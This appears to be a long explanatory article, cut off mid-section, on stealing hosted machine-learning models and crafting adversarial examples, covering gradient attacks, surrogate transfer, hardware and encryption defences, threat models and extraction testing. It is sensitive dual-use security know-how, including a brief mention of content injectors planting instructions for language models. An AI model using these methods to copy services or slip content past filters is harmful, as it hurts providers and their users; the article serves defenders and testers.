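# Model stealing and adversarial examples against deep networks offered as services

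## How a model behind an interface can be copied or fooled

A machine-learning service is a trained model that a company runs on its own computers and lets other people use over the internet. A customer's program sends an input, such as a photograph, through an application programming interface (API) and gets the model's answer back, usually for a small charge per request. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell this kind of access. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training interfaces, through which customers build their own models, from prediction interfaces, which only return answers. Either the customer or the provider may have trained the model behind a prediction interface. Google's former Prediction API was meant for models that customers trained on their own data, whereas its Cloud Vision API offers a model that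 Google trained on large amounts of its own data (*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, 2018).

A prediction service normally withholds its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine every answer, but this does not make the model safe. An attacker who sends enough requests can use the answers to train a second model that behaves like the first, which is called model extraction or model stealing. An attacker can also look for an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. The model under attack is usually called the target model.

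### What one request returns

How much an attacker learns from a request depends on the form of the answer. A deep network that classifies images ends in a layer that computes one raw number for each class. These numbers are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into confidence scores: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the scores are positive and add up to 1. The service can then return every score, only the top few, or the name of the winning class alone, the hard label. For an invented model with four classes, one photograph might give these answers:

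| Form of output | Answer |
|---|---|
| Logits | lighthouse 5.0, tower 3.0, ship 2.0, rock 0.0 |
| Confidence scores | lighthouse 0.84, tower 0.11, ship 0.04, rock 0.01 |
| Top two classes | lighthouse 0.84, tower 0.11 |
| Hard label | lighthouse |

Unrounded confidence scores reveal almost as much as logits do. The natural logarithm of the ratio of two scores equals the difference between their logits, so an attacker can recover the logits up to a constant added to all of them. Rounding the scores removes more information. The two-decimal scores in the table give a difference of 4.4 between the logits for lighthouse and rock, but the true difference is 5.0. A hard label reveals only which logit was the largest.

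Commercial services vary in how much detail they return. The sample response in AWS's *DetectLabels*, the documentation for an Amazon image-labelling service, lists a lighthouse at 98.4629, a rock at 79.2097 and the sea at 75.061. Each label is scored separately because a picture can contain all three things, so the figures do not add up to 100. Customers can cap the number of labels, and by default the service leaves out any label below 55% confidence. A sample response from Google Cloud gives "Street" a score of 0.87294734. For some questions about faces, such as whether a person looks joyful or wears a hat, the same service returns one of five phrases running from "very unlikely" to "very likely". These phrases are less detailed than a numerical score, but the purpose stated in Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* is to keep results stable across model upgrades, not secrecy.

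A language model goes through similar stages for each token (a word or part of one) it generates. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities and picks one token. The customer usually gets only the generated text, though some interfaces also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens.

### White-box and black-box access

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) calls a hosted model white-box if users may download it and black-box if they can only send it queries. The same terms describe attackers. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can compute anything the owner can, including how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. In practice there is a range between the two, since an attacker without the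 weights may still know roughly how the network is built or what data it was trained on. A claim that a model withstands "black-box attacks" therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker knows and which form of output the attacker gets.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let *f* be the classifier, so that *f*(*x*) is its hard label for the input *x*. An alteration *d* makes an adversarial example out of *x* if

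‖*d*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

Here ε (epsilon) is the perturbation limit, and ‖*d*‖ is the size of the alteration, measured by a stated norm. The definition assumes that the model labeled *x* correctly and that a person would give *x* + *d* the same label as *x*. The limit is meant to make the second assumption plausible.

Most work on images uses one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a grey picture of 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 1.0. Turning one black pixel white gives 1.0 for both norms. A small L-infinity limit therefore allows a faint change across the whole picture but rules out a single bright dot.

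An epsilon is meaningless without its norm and pixel scale. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled the image classifier GoogLeNet with an L-infinity limit of 0.007, which in that network's units is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they used 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This change is visible, but people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink. Norms only roughly capture what people notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the L-infinity norm but calls fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research. Norms suit text even less, because the attacks on language systems described in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and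 colleagues, 2026) rely on paraphrases and edits, which have no natural epsilon.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label *t*, so that *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, studied the targeted form. Its method searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen label while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. In its best-known illustration, the classifier AlexNet labelled a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes too faint to see. Targeted attacks are harder, so a low success rate for them is little evidence that untargeted attacks will also fail.

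Adversarial changes can do more damage than much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of digits, which left them barely readable to people, and a classifier still got 51% right. Alterations of about 0.06, computed for the specific model, reduced accuracy to zero.

### Why many small changes add up

A linear model shows why a computed alteration is effective. Suppose the model takes 10,000 numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the score for some input *x* is 0.6.

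The attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. They lower every input that has a positive weight by that amount and raise every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so changing 10,000 inputs lowers it by 1.0. The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the answer changes to "no".

If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the effects would have cancelled. The typical shift in the score would then be 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times less. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score can move by ε*mn*, which grows with *n* while the L-infinity norm of the alteration stays at ε. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the same attack would have moved the score by only 0.01. They also tried the attack on a real linear model that told 3s from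 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At an epsilon of 0.25, its error rate rose to 99%.

### The gradient sign method and its iterated form

A deep network has no single weight per input, but it has something that plays the same part locally. During training, a loss function *L* measures how wrong the network's output is for the correct label *y*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇*L*, lists how fast the loss would rise as each pixel value increased. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

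*d* = ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*)).

The fast gradient sign method needs only one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, to find a change to the input that raises the loss for the correct label. On MNIST, with a maximum change per pixel (epsilon) of 0.25, the method made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A high confidence score therefore doesn't show that an input is clean. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead changes the input to lower the loss for the target label *t*.

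Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that deep networks are fooled because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation has not held up well in its pure form. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its gradient-sign version do not lie in the same linear region of a network, and that there is more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models and a fair guide to how tiny changes can accumulate, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

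Non-linearity also gives the attacker a reason not to stop at one step, since a gradient computed at *x* may point the wrong way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the L-infinity version that *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, sets out, it starts from the input plus random noise *u* of at most ε per pixel and repeats one update:

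*x*₀ = *x* + *u*

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the result back within the limit. Under the L-infinity norm, the projection clips the change to each pixel. If ε is 0.03 and a pixel differs from its original value by 0.04, the projection reduces the difference to 0.03. Under the L2 norm, if the alteration as a whole is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

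The random start lets a tester repeat the attack from many places. Mądry and colleagues did so from 100,000 starting points around single test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, but granted that isolated inputs with much higher loss might exist where such methods rarely find them. If PGD fails against a model, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the model resists attacks within the stated limit.

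### How a copy helps an attacker fool the original

Both methods need the gradient, and computing it directly requires the model's weights. If a service keeps its weights private, an attacker can compute gradients on another model instead and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also work against the service. This attacker-controlled model is called a surrogate (many papers say "substitute"). An adversarial example transfers when it succeeds against a model other than the one it was built on.

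One way to get a surrogate is extraction, in which the attacker sends inputs to the target, records the answers and trains a copy on them. The copy's accuracy is how often it is right, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target. If the target labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, a copy that repeats all its answers, mistakes included, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A copy that labels 95 correctly is more accurate, but its fidelity is at most 95%. A business that wants a cheap rival product cares mainly about accuracy, while an attacker who wants to predict the target's mistakes needs fidelity. Parameter recovery, the most complete form of extraction, yields the target's own weights, either exactly or up to changes that don't affect its behaviour, such as reordering the neurons within a layer.

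Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It is theft when done without permission, so it is impossible to tell from the training procedure alone whether a model was stolen.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) combines model copying with adversarial examples in an attack that needs only hard labels from the target. The attacker first uses a query budget, the number of requests they can make, to label a set of inputs, and trains a surrogate on them. They have white-box access to this surrogate, so they can run the gradient sign method or PGD on it as often as they like. They then send only the finished adversarial example to the target, so its operator sees the queries used to train the surrogate and the final input, but none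 of the search in between.

The surrogate does not have to be a good copy. Papernot and colleagues tried to match the target's decision boundaries, where its answer changes from one class to another, using few queries, and did not try to maximise accuracy. A service can therefore be vulnerable to transferred attacks even if copies of it perform poorly as products. An attacker can also train a surrogate independently on similar data, without extracting it from the target, so measures against copying block only some of the ways to fool a model.

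Transfer is also unreliable. When Szegedy and colleagues built examples on each of six small digit classifiers and fed them to the other five, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair. Mądry and colleagues found that transferred attacks were weaker than white-box ones against networks trained to resist altered inputs. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy under white-box PGD and more than 64% under transferred attacks. Testing with full access to the weights therefore comes closer to measuring the worst case.

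### How the field developed

Research on fooling machine-learning systems began before 2014, although Tekeste and colleagues describe a widespread misconception that it started then, with deep networks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, had already linked querying a model to getting past it. They studied a spammer who can test messages against a filter and wants to get one through with as little change as possible. They proved that for linear filters the spammer can come close to the best possible message without learning the whole filter, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that the best image networks of the day failed on imperceptibly altered pictures, and that some of those pictures fooled other networks too. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues extracted models from the commercial services of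 Amazon and BigML, and listed evading spam and malware detectors among the uses of a stolen model. Papernot and colleagues, in a paper presented at a conference in 2017, used queries to train a surrogate for a deep network hosted by the company MetaMind, which then misclassified 84.24% of the examples they had built on the surrogate.

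## Choosing how to share the model and which attackers to plan for

A company can keep its model on its own servers, put it on customers' devices or publish the weights. This choice determines whether attackers have only the model's answers to work from, and whether the company can see an attack happening. Resellers, protected hardware and encryption change who sees what, but attackers who can submit inputs and read the answers can still try to copy or fool the model.

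| Form of sharing | What an attacker sees | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Their own inputs and answers, and response times | Copying from answers, sometimes parameter recovery, adversarial examples found through queries or transfer |
| Resale through an intermediary | Customers see the same as above; the intermediary sees every customer's inputs and answers | The same attacks, plus copying by the intermediary and secret substitution of another model |
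| Model on the customer's device | The weights, if the model is an ordinary file; otherwise inputs and answers | White-box attacks, or copying from answers with no query limit |
| Protected hardware on the device | Answers, and everything outside the protected area | Copying from answers, transferred adversarial examples, physical measurements of the device |
| Encrypted inference | Decrypted answers | Copying from answers, adversarial examples |
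| Released weights | Everything | White-box adversarial examples; copying takes only a download |

### Interfaces, resellers, devices and released weights

A provider that offers a model through a public interface receives every request and can respond to an attack by changing what the service returns. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on hosted language models, describes how researchers recovered one layer of OpenAI's production models through an interface that exposed token probabilities. Providers later restricted the features that the attack needed.

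A reseller passes its customers' requests on to the provider. It sees all their inputs and answers, so it could train a copy without sending any extra queries. It can also make attackers harder to tell apart, because many customers' requests may reach the provider through one account. Customers cannot tell from individual answers which model produced them, so a security test run through a reseller may test the wrong model. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models, which found that the distribution of answers at 11 of 31 endpoints differed from that of Meta's published weights.

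Running the model on a phone gives faster answers and keeps customers' data private, but the provider can no longer count or limit queries. If the app contains the model as an ordinary file, users can extract the weights. If the developer compiles the model into the app or encrypts the file, users see only the inputs that the app collects and the final answer, unless they can read the device's memory. In *SODA*, Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2023) found that this slowed attackers but didn't stop them. They sent random queries to a neural network that recognises physical activities from phone sensors, and found every class it could output in 0.09 seconds with white-box access and 18 seconds with black-box access. Listing the possible outputs is much easier than copying a model, but it could expose, for example, the range of credit offers a bank makes.

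Someone who holds the device can also measure its power consumption, timing and electromagnetic emissions. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists all of these as sources of information for extraction.

Publishing the weights gives everyone permanent white-box access, because the company cannot recall files that people have downloaded. Attackers no longer need to extract the model, and they can run PGD on it directly. If the company also hosts a modified version, attackers can use the public weights as a surrogate for it, and their success rate depends on how closely the two models match.

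### Splitting a network between protected and ordinary hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A developer can run a model inside one on a customer's device, so that the customer gets answers but never the weights. However, *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can slow the model by up to 50 times. Data centres have a faster option in NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which have built-in protection. Zhou and colleagues report that it adds less than 7% overhead for most language-model queries. In data centres, though, the protection mainly keeps customers' data from the provider, and it doesn't stop a customer from copying the model using its answers.

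To get acceptable speed on devices, developers have tried splitting the network. The protected area holds the part they consider secret, an ordinary GPU runs the rest, and the two exchange intermediate results as an input passes through the layers. Zhang and colleagues found five ways of choosing the secret part in earlier work:

- the layers nearest the output
- the layers nearest the input
- randomly chosen layers in between
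- the weights with the largest absolute values
- the non-linear steps, with the other layers disguised by simple transformations

They tested one published design of each kind. Their attacker could make only a few queries, fewer than 1% of the number of training examples, but could also use public models and the exposed part of the network. Each design was meant to leave this attacker no better off than if the whole network were protected and returned only hard labels, but with every design the attacker's copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies of a fully protected network. Without any protection the figure was 4.24, so splitting the network reduced the copy's accuracy by only about a tenth.

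The designs failed because developers usually train a public network further on private data before deciding which part to hide. By then, training has changed weights throughout the network, so the exposed part carries private information too. Hiding more of the network helps, but the amount needed varied between models and datasets, so a developer cannot reuse a setting that worked elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative, TEESlice, that splits the network before training. A public network stays unchanged on the GPU, while the developer trains small extra pieces on the private data and keeps them in the protected area. An automatic procedure then removes as many of these pieces as it can without losing accuracy. In their tests, TEESlice resisted copying as well as a fully protected network did, with about a tenth of the overhead of earlier splits.

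ConvShatter, a 2026 design, instead disguises the private weights and puts them on the GPU. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) explains that the design relies on convolution, the main operation in many image networks. Convolution is linear, so applying a sum of filters gives the same result as applying each filter separately and adding the results. The developer breaks every filter into a remainder and some shared pieces, adds decoys and shuffles the order. The GPU applies all of them, and the protected area, which stores the order and the multipliers, then combines the right results.

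For example, a weight of 5 could be split so that the GPU holds 2 and 6 while the protected area holds the multiplier 0.5, since 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. For an input of 10, the GPU returns 20 and 60, and the protected area computes 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50, which equals 5 × 10. The protected area also adds random noise to each input before sending it to the GPU and later subtracts the noise's precomputed effect, so the GPU never receives the true input.

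Attackers have undone several earlier disguises, so there is reason to be cautious about new ones. Zheng and colleagues also assume that nobody can read or tamper with the protected area, although Zhou and colleagues point out that side-channel attacks on such hardware are well known. Even if the disguise holds, the attacker can still train a copy from the model's answers, and on a device they can make unlimited queries unless the protected area enforces a limit.

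### Why encrypted inference leaves copying possible

Encrypted inference lets a network process an input that its operator cannot read. With homomorphic encryption, the customer encrypts the input, the server computes on the encrypted numbers, and the customer decrypts the result. The weights can stay on the server. With secure multi-party computation, several computers hold random-looking shares of the input and the weights and compute the answer together.

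Suppose a model has one weight, 7, split into shares between two computers that keep only the last two digits of any result. One holds 95 and the other holds 12, which add up to 107, or 07. Neither computer can work out the weight from its share alone. For an input of 3, each computer triples its share and keeps the last two digits, which gives 85 and 36. The customer adds these to get 121, or 21, which is 7 × 3. But a customer who knows that 3 produces 21 can work out that the weight is 7.

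A deep network's answers carry information about how it behaves, even though its weights can't be recovered with one division. Customers of an encrypted service receive essentially the same answers as customers of an ordinary one, and can train a copy on them in the same way. Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, therefore conclude that both techniques need separate controls on outputs. They inferred this from how the techniques work and did not test it by trying to copy encrypted models. Encryption may even help an attacker, because a provider who cannot read the inputs cannot check them for signs of an attack.

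Encrypted inference is also slow. Trieu and colleagues simulated 70 simultaneous users of an AlexNet trained to classify heartbeat recordings. The average response took 0.19 seconds without encrypted inference, 77 seconds with three computers sharing the work, and 52 minutes with homomorphic encryption, of which 41 minutes was queuing. Encrypted inference makes sense for customers such as hospitals that cannot reveal their inputs. A provider mainly worried about copying gains little from it.

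### Writing a threat model

A threat model describes the attacker that a service must withstand, in enough detail for a tester to play the part. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, describe attackers by their goal, their knowledge and their capabilities. For a hosted model, it is useful to list data, output access and query budget separately. A company that screens photographs for banned content might write down these two attackers:

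| | Rival company | User posting banned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A copy with at least 90% of the target's accuracy | One banned picture that the model accepts |
| Knowledge | The type of network, but not its weights | The published content rules |
| Data | Ten million unlabelled photographs | A few hundred banned pictures |
| Output access | Confidence scores through a paid account | Hard label: accepted or rejected |
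| Query budget | 10 million calls | 100 attempts before the company closes the account |

For the user posting banned pictures, the threat model should also specify a perturbation limit and its norm, or allow any change that leaves the content recognisable to people. Writing the entries down shows which attacker a defence would affect. For example, replacing confidence scores with hard labels would make the rival's task harder but would not affect the user posting pictures, who never saw the scores.

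A company can easily leave out attackers it has not thought of. Zhou and colleagues offer a checklist for language-model services, with six classes of adversary and five trust boundaries, which are the places where parties that do not trust each other exchange data:

- Between customer and interface, *query-only users* send requests and read the answers, while *customisation users* upload data for further training.
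- Between customers who share hardware, *side-channel observers* infer other people's requests from response times. They may also watch encrypted network traffic.
- Inside the text that the model reads, *content injectors* place instructions in web pages or documents that an application will retrieve.
- Between customer and provider, a dishonest *provider or intermediary* can read data, swap the model or overstate usage.
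- Between the provider and its suppliers, *supply-chain attackers* tamper with training data, model files or software.

Both attackers in the photograph example are query-only users.

Zhou and colleagues used this scheme to classify published research. They searched four literature databases for work up to June 2026 and found 2,316 records, of which 91 passed screening. They found another 29 by following citations and running extra searches. The 120 studies consist of 52 attacks, 18 measurements or benchmarks, and 50 defences. One author classified all of them, and a second independently classified 30 as a check.

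Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 (64.3%) included a production service, compared with 15 of the 50 defence studies (30.0%). Part of the gap is probably because anyone with an account can attack a service, whereas 30 of the 50 defences work only if the provider installs them. The collection is incomplete and covers only language models. Still, providers should expect a defence's published results to come from a model that the defence's inventors controlled, and should test the defence on their own service before relying on it.

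### What a query budget costs

A query budget is easier to judge as an amount of money. If 1,000 queries cost $1, for example, 50,000 cost $50 and 10 million cost $10,000.

Training a model without copying the service means paying people to label the data. At a hypothetical price of five cents per label, 50,000 labels cost 2,500 dollars and 10 million cost 500,000. The service's answers cost a tenth of a cent each, so using them saves money on labeling unless copying takes more than 50 times as many examples. If training on 50,000 examples costs another 2,000 dollars, the total is 2,050 dollars with the service's answers and 4,500 with human labels. Doubling the query price would add only 50 dollars to the attacker's total. With 10 million examples and a training cost of 20,000 dollars, the totals are 30,000 and 520,000 dollars.

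Ordinary prices are a weak defence against copying. Recovering a layer of OpenAI's production models cost less than 20 dollars, according to Zhou and colleagues. Rate limits can matter more. At ten queries per second, 50,000 queries take 83 minutes, but 10 million take almost 12 days.

Attackers can also pool their query budgets. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of collusion between attackers, describes someone who queries a model until they find an adversarial example. This person normally throws away the other answers, but could sell them to someone training a copy of the model. A threat model with a separate query budget for each account would not cover this.

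Researchers often assume that attackers can make a different number of queries than companies allow. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI and found that access tended to be either very limited or unlimited. Outsiders could make no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 16%, and an unlimited number in about 16%. Only 12% of respondents reported a limit between 100 and 100,000, yet 25 of the 40 model-stealing papers in the comparison needed that many queries. Those attacks would still work against a service with no limit, and a public paid interface has no limit unless its operator sets one.

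### What practitioners know about real attackers

Attackers may not use the methods that researchers study. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that attackers mostly rely on simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples low priority. The paper found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms.

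Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

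Attackers also face more than a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam system as having several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block large-scale attacks such as repeated querying, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the system does not respond immediately, a spammer gets little feedback from each attempt.

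This evidence is limited because it comes mainly from phishing and spam, and because an incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they could not prove the claim in their title. Many companies may also lack the staff to notice an attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine-learning engineers and incident responders did not have the skills to secure such systems.

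*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes how the email security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the headers of scanned emails. Researchers used the scores to train a surrogate and then got messages past the real filter. This shows that the attack works on a commercial product, but the attackers were not criminals. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most attack research concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about model theft and tampering with training data. Providers have since reported large-scale copying of language models.

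Gradient-based tests are useful even if real attackers guess. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best one, which is a less efficient version of the same search. The contest results suggest first running an easier test, in which someone who knows the field gets a few hundred attempts to fool the service.

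## Measuring how cheaply a model's behaviour can be copied

The most direct way to learn how many queries it takes to copy a model is to copy it. A tester takes the role of the rival company in the threat model, with the same data, form of output and query budget, and trains a model on the service's answers. The tester then plots the copy's quality against the number of queries, and the provider can convert the query counts into costs using its own prices.

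### Running the test

1. Set aside test inputs with known correct labels. Neither the target's training data nor the tester's queries may include them.
2. Choose the query inputs from data that the attacker could get.
3. Send them through the real interface and record the answers in the form that customers receive. Full scores read from an internal log would make the service look easier to copy than it is.
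4. Train copies on the first 1,000 answers, then on 5,000, 10,000 and so on up to the budget. Repeat each run with different random seeds.
5. Plot each copy's accuracy and fidelity on the test inputs against the number of queries, with the target's own accuracy as a line across the plot.
6. Train a baseline, which is the same network with the same starting weights and inputs, but with labels that don't come from the target.

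In step 4, training usually minimises −Σ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ, summed over all queries, where *p*ₖ is the target's score for class *k* and *q*ₖ is the copy's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of scores match, so a copy can learn from "lighthouse 0.84, tower 0.11" that a picture looks a little like a tower.

The fidelity of a copy usually rises more slowly as the number of queries grows. Liang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, quote figures for InverseNet, an attack tested on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Fidelity was 45% after 1,000 queries, 70% after 5,000, 81% after 10,000 and 82% after 15,000. A limit of 12,000 queries would barely have hindered this attacker, while a limit of 1,000 would have left them with a poor copy.

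The rest of the plot is hard to interpret without the baseline. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) copied an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They queried it with the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The best-matching copy agreed with the target 96.2% of the time, by a lenient measure that considers the top five classes instead of one. A network of the same design, trained on ImageNet's own labels without any of the target's answers, agreed with it 95.1% of the time, so the 1.3 million queries improved agreement by about one percentage point.

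Jagielski and colleagues counted this as a success because the attacker ended up with a better classifier than ImageNet's labels alone had produced. A provider could reasonably worry less, since anyone with ImageNet can reach most of that accuracy without querying the service. When no public labels exist, the tester has to pay people to label data for the baseline, and the useful comparison is between the cost of those labels and the cost of the queries.

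### How a copy can be accurate but not faithful

Suppose the target is right on 90 of 100 test inputs and the copy on 88, yet they give the same answer on only 80. The counts could look like this:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 79 | 11 |
| Target wrong | 9 | 1 (same wrong answer) |

The copy's accuracy is (79 + 9)/100 = 88%, and its fidelity is (79 + 1)/100 = 80%. The copy is almost as accurate as the target but a poor guide to the target's mistakes, because the two share only one of the copy's 12 mistakes. This can't be inferred from the accuracies alone, since accuracies of 90% and 88% are consistent with any fidelity from 78% to 98%.

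Randomness in training makes it hard to copy a model with high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues measured its effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the target's training data and settings, and trained copies on the target's answers ten times. With different random starting weights and a different order of examples, the copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test pictures. Using the target's random seeds for both raised agreement only to 93.7%, because GPU arithmetic varies slightly from run to run.

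The same researchers got 97.6% fidelity when they copied a classifier of house numbers, so this is not a general ceiling. But agreement fell sharply on inputs other than ordinary pictures, to 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise when the seeds differed. A tester worried about transferred attacks should therefore measure agreement on altered inputs separately. If the provider has trained the target to resist such inputs, the tester should also check whether the copy resists them.

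### Solving the equations of a simple model

For some simple models, an attacker can calculate a perfect copy instead of training one. Logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no questions, multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to a constant called the bias. It then converts the total *z* into a confidence score *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). An attacker who sees *p* can recover *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the weights and the bias. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

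With three inputs, four queries reveal everything:

| Input | Answer *p* | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | bias = 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1.0 | first weight = 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | −2.0 | second weight = −2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.622 | 0.5 | third weight = 0.5 |

The attacker no longer needs the service. For the input (1, 1, 1), the total is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the model would output 0.378.

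Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regression models for a range of public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They then attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML:

| Service and model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, income from census data | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree for credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |

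Each copy gave the same answer as the target on every input the attackers tested, and the two Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. The census model took extra queries because Amazon sorted numerical inputs into ranges, and the attackers first had to find the boundaries. A decision tree has no equations to solve, so they changed one input at a time and used the label and confidence score to identify which branch had produced the answer.

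The method also worked on a small neural network with 20 hidden nodes and 2,225 unknown parameters, but the attackers had to fit the parameters step by step because the equations no longer had a direct solution. The copy agreed with the target on 98.2% of test inputs after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. When services returned only hard labels, attacks on several kinds of model still reached more than 99% agreement but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

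These results are now mainly of historical interest, although a company that sells predictions from logistic regression should still take them seriously, because they show that a narrow interface doesn't protect a simple model. We can learn little from them about how hard it is to copy a modern deep network. The Instagram classifier had 193 million parameters, so at five queries per parameter, the ratio that gave 99.96% above, an attacker would need almost a billion queries. People who copy deep networks usually settle for similar behaviour, and the effort then depends mostly on where they get their query inputs.

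### Querying with real photographs

Knockoff Nets, a method from 2019, uses whatever photographs are easy to get. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes an attacker who knows nothing about the target's design, its training data or even the meaning of its classes. The attacker sends the target a sample of ImageNet pictures, records all the confidence scores for each, and uses them to train a copy that starts from a public pretrained network. Many of the pictures show nothing the target was built to recognise, but its scores for them still carry information about what it responds to.

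The pictures cost nothing, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) puts the number of queries in the thousands. But the method depends on good starting weights. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, reports that it performed well even when the copy had a different architecture from the target, provided both models were pretrained.

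Borrowed pictures work better the more closely they resemble the target's training data. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Querying it with CIFAR-100, a similar set of colour photographs with different classes, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Pictures of house numbers gave 66.6% at best, and handwritten digits 37.2%. The difficulty of the target's task also matters. When the target classified house numbers, even random noise produced a copy with more than 84% accuracy.

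A provider whose data is rare therefore has some natural protection. One whose model sorts everyday photographs has hardly any.

### Choosing queries carefully, or making fewer of them

If each query costs money, it seems sensible to send only the most informative ones, which is called active selection. In the version called ActiveThief, the attacker trains a first copy on a few answers, uses the copy to group the remaining pictures by similarity, and sends the picture at the centre of each group. The attacker then retrains the copy and repeats the process.

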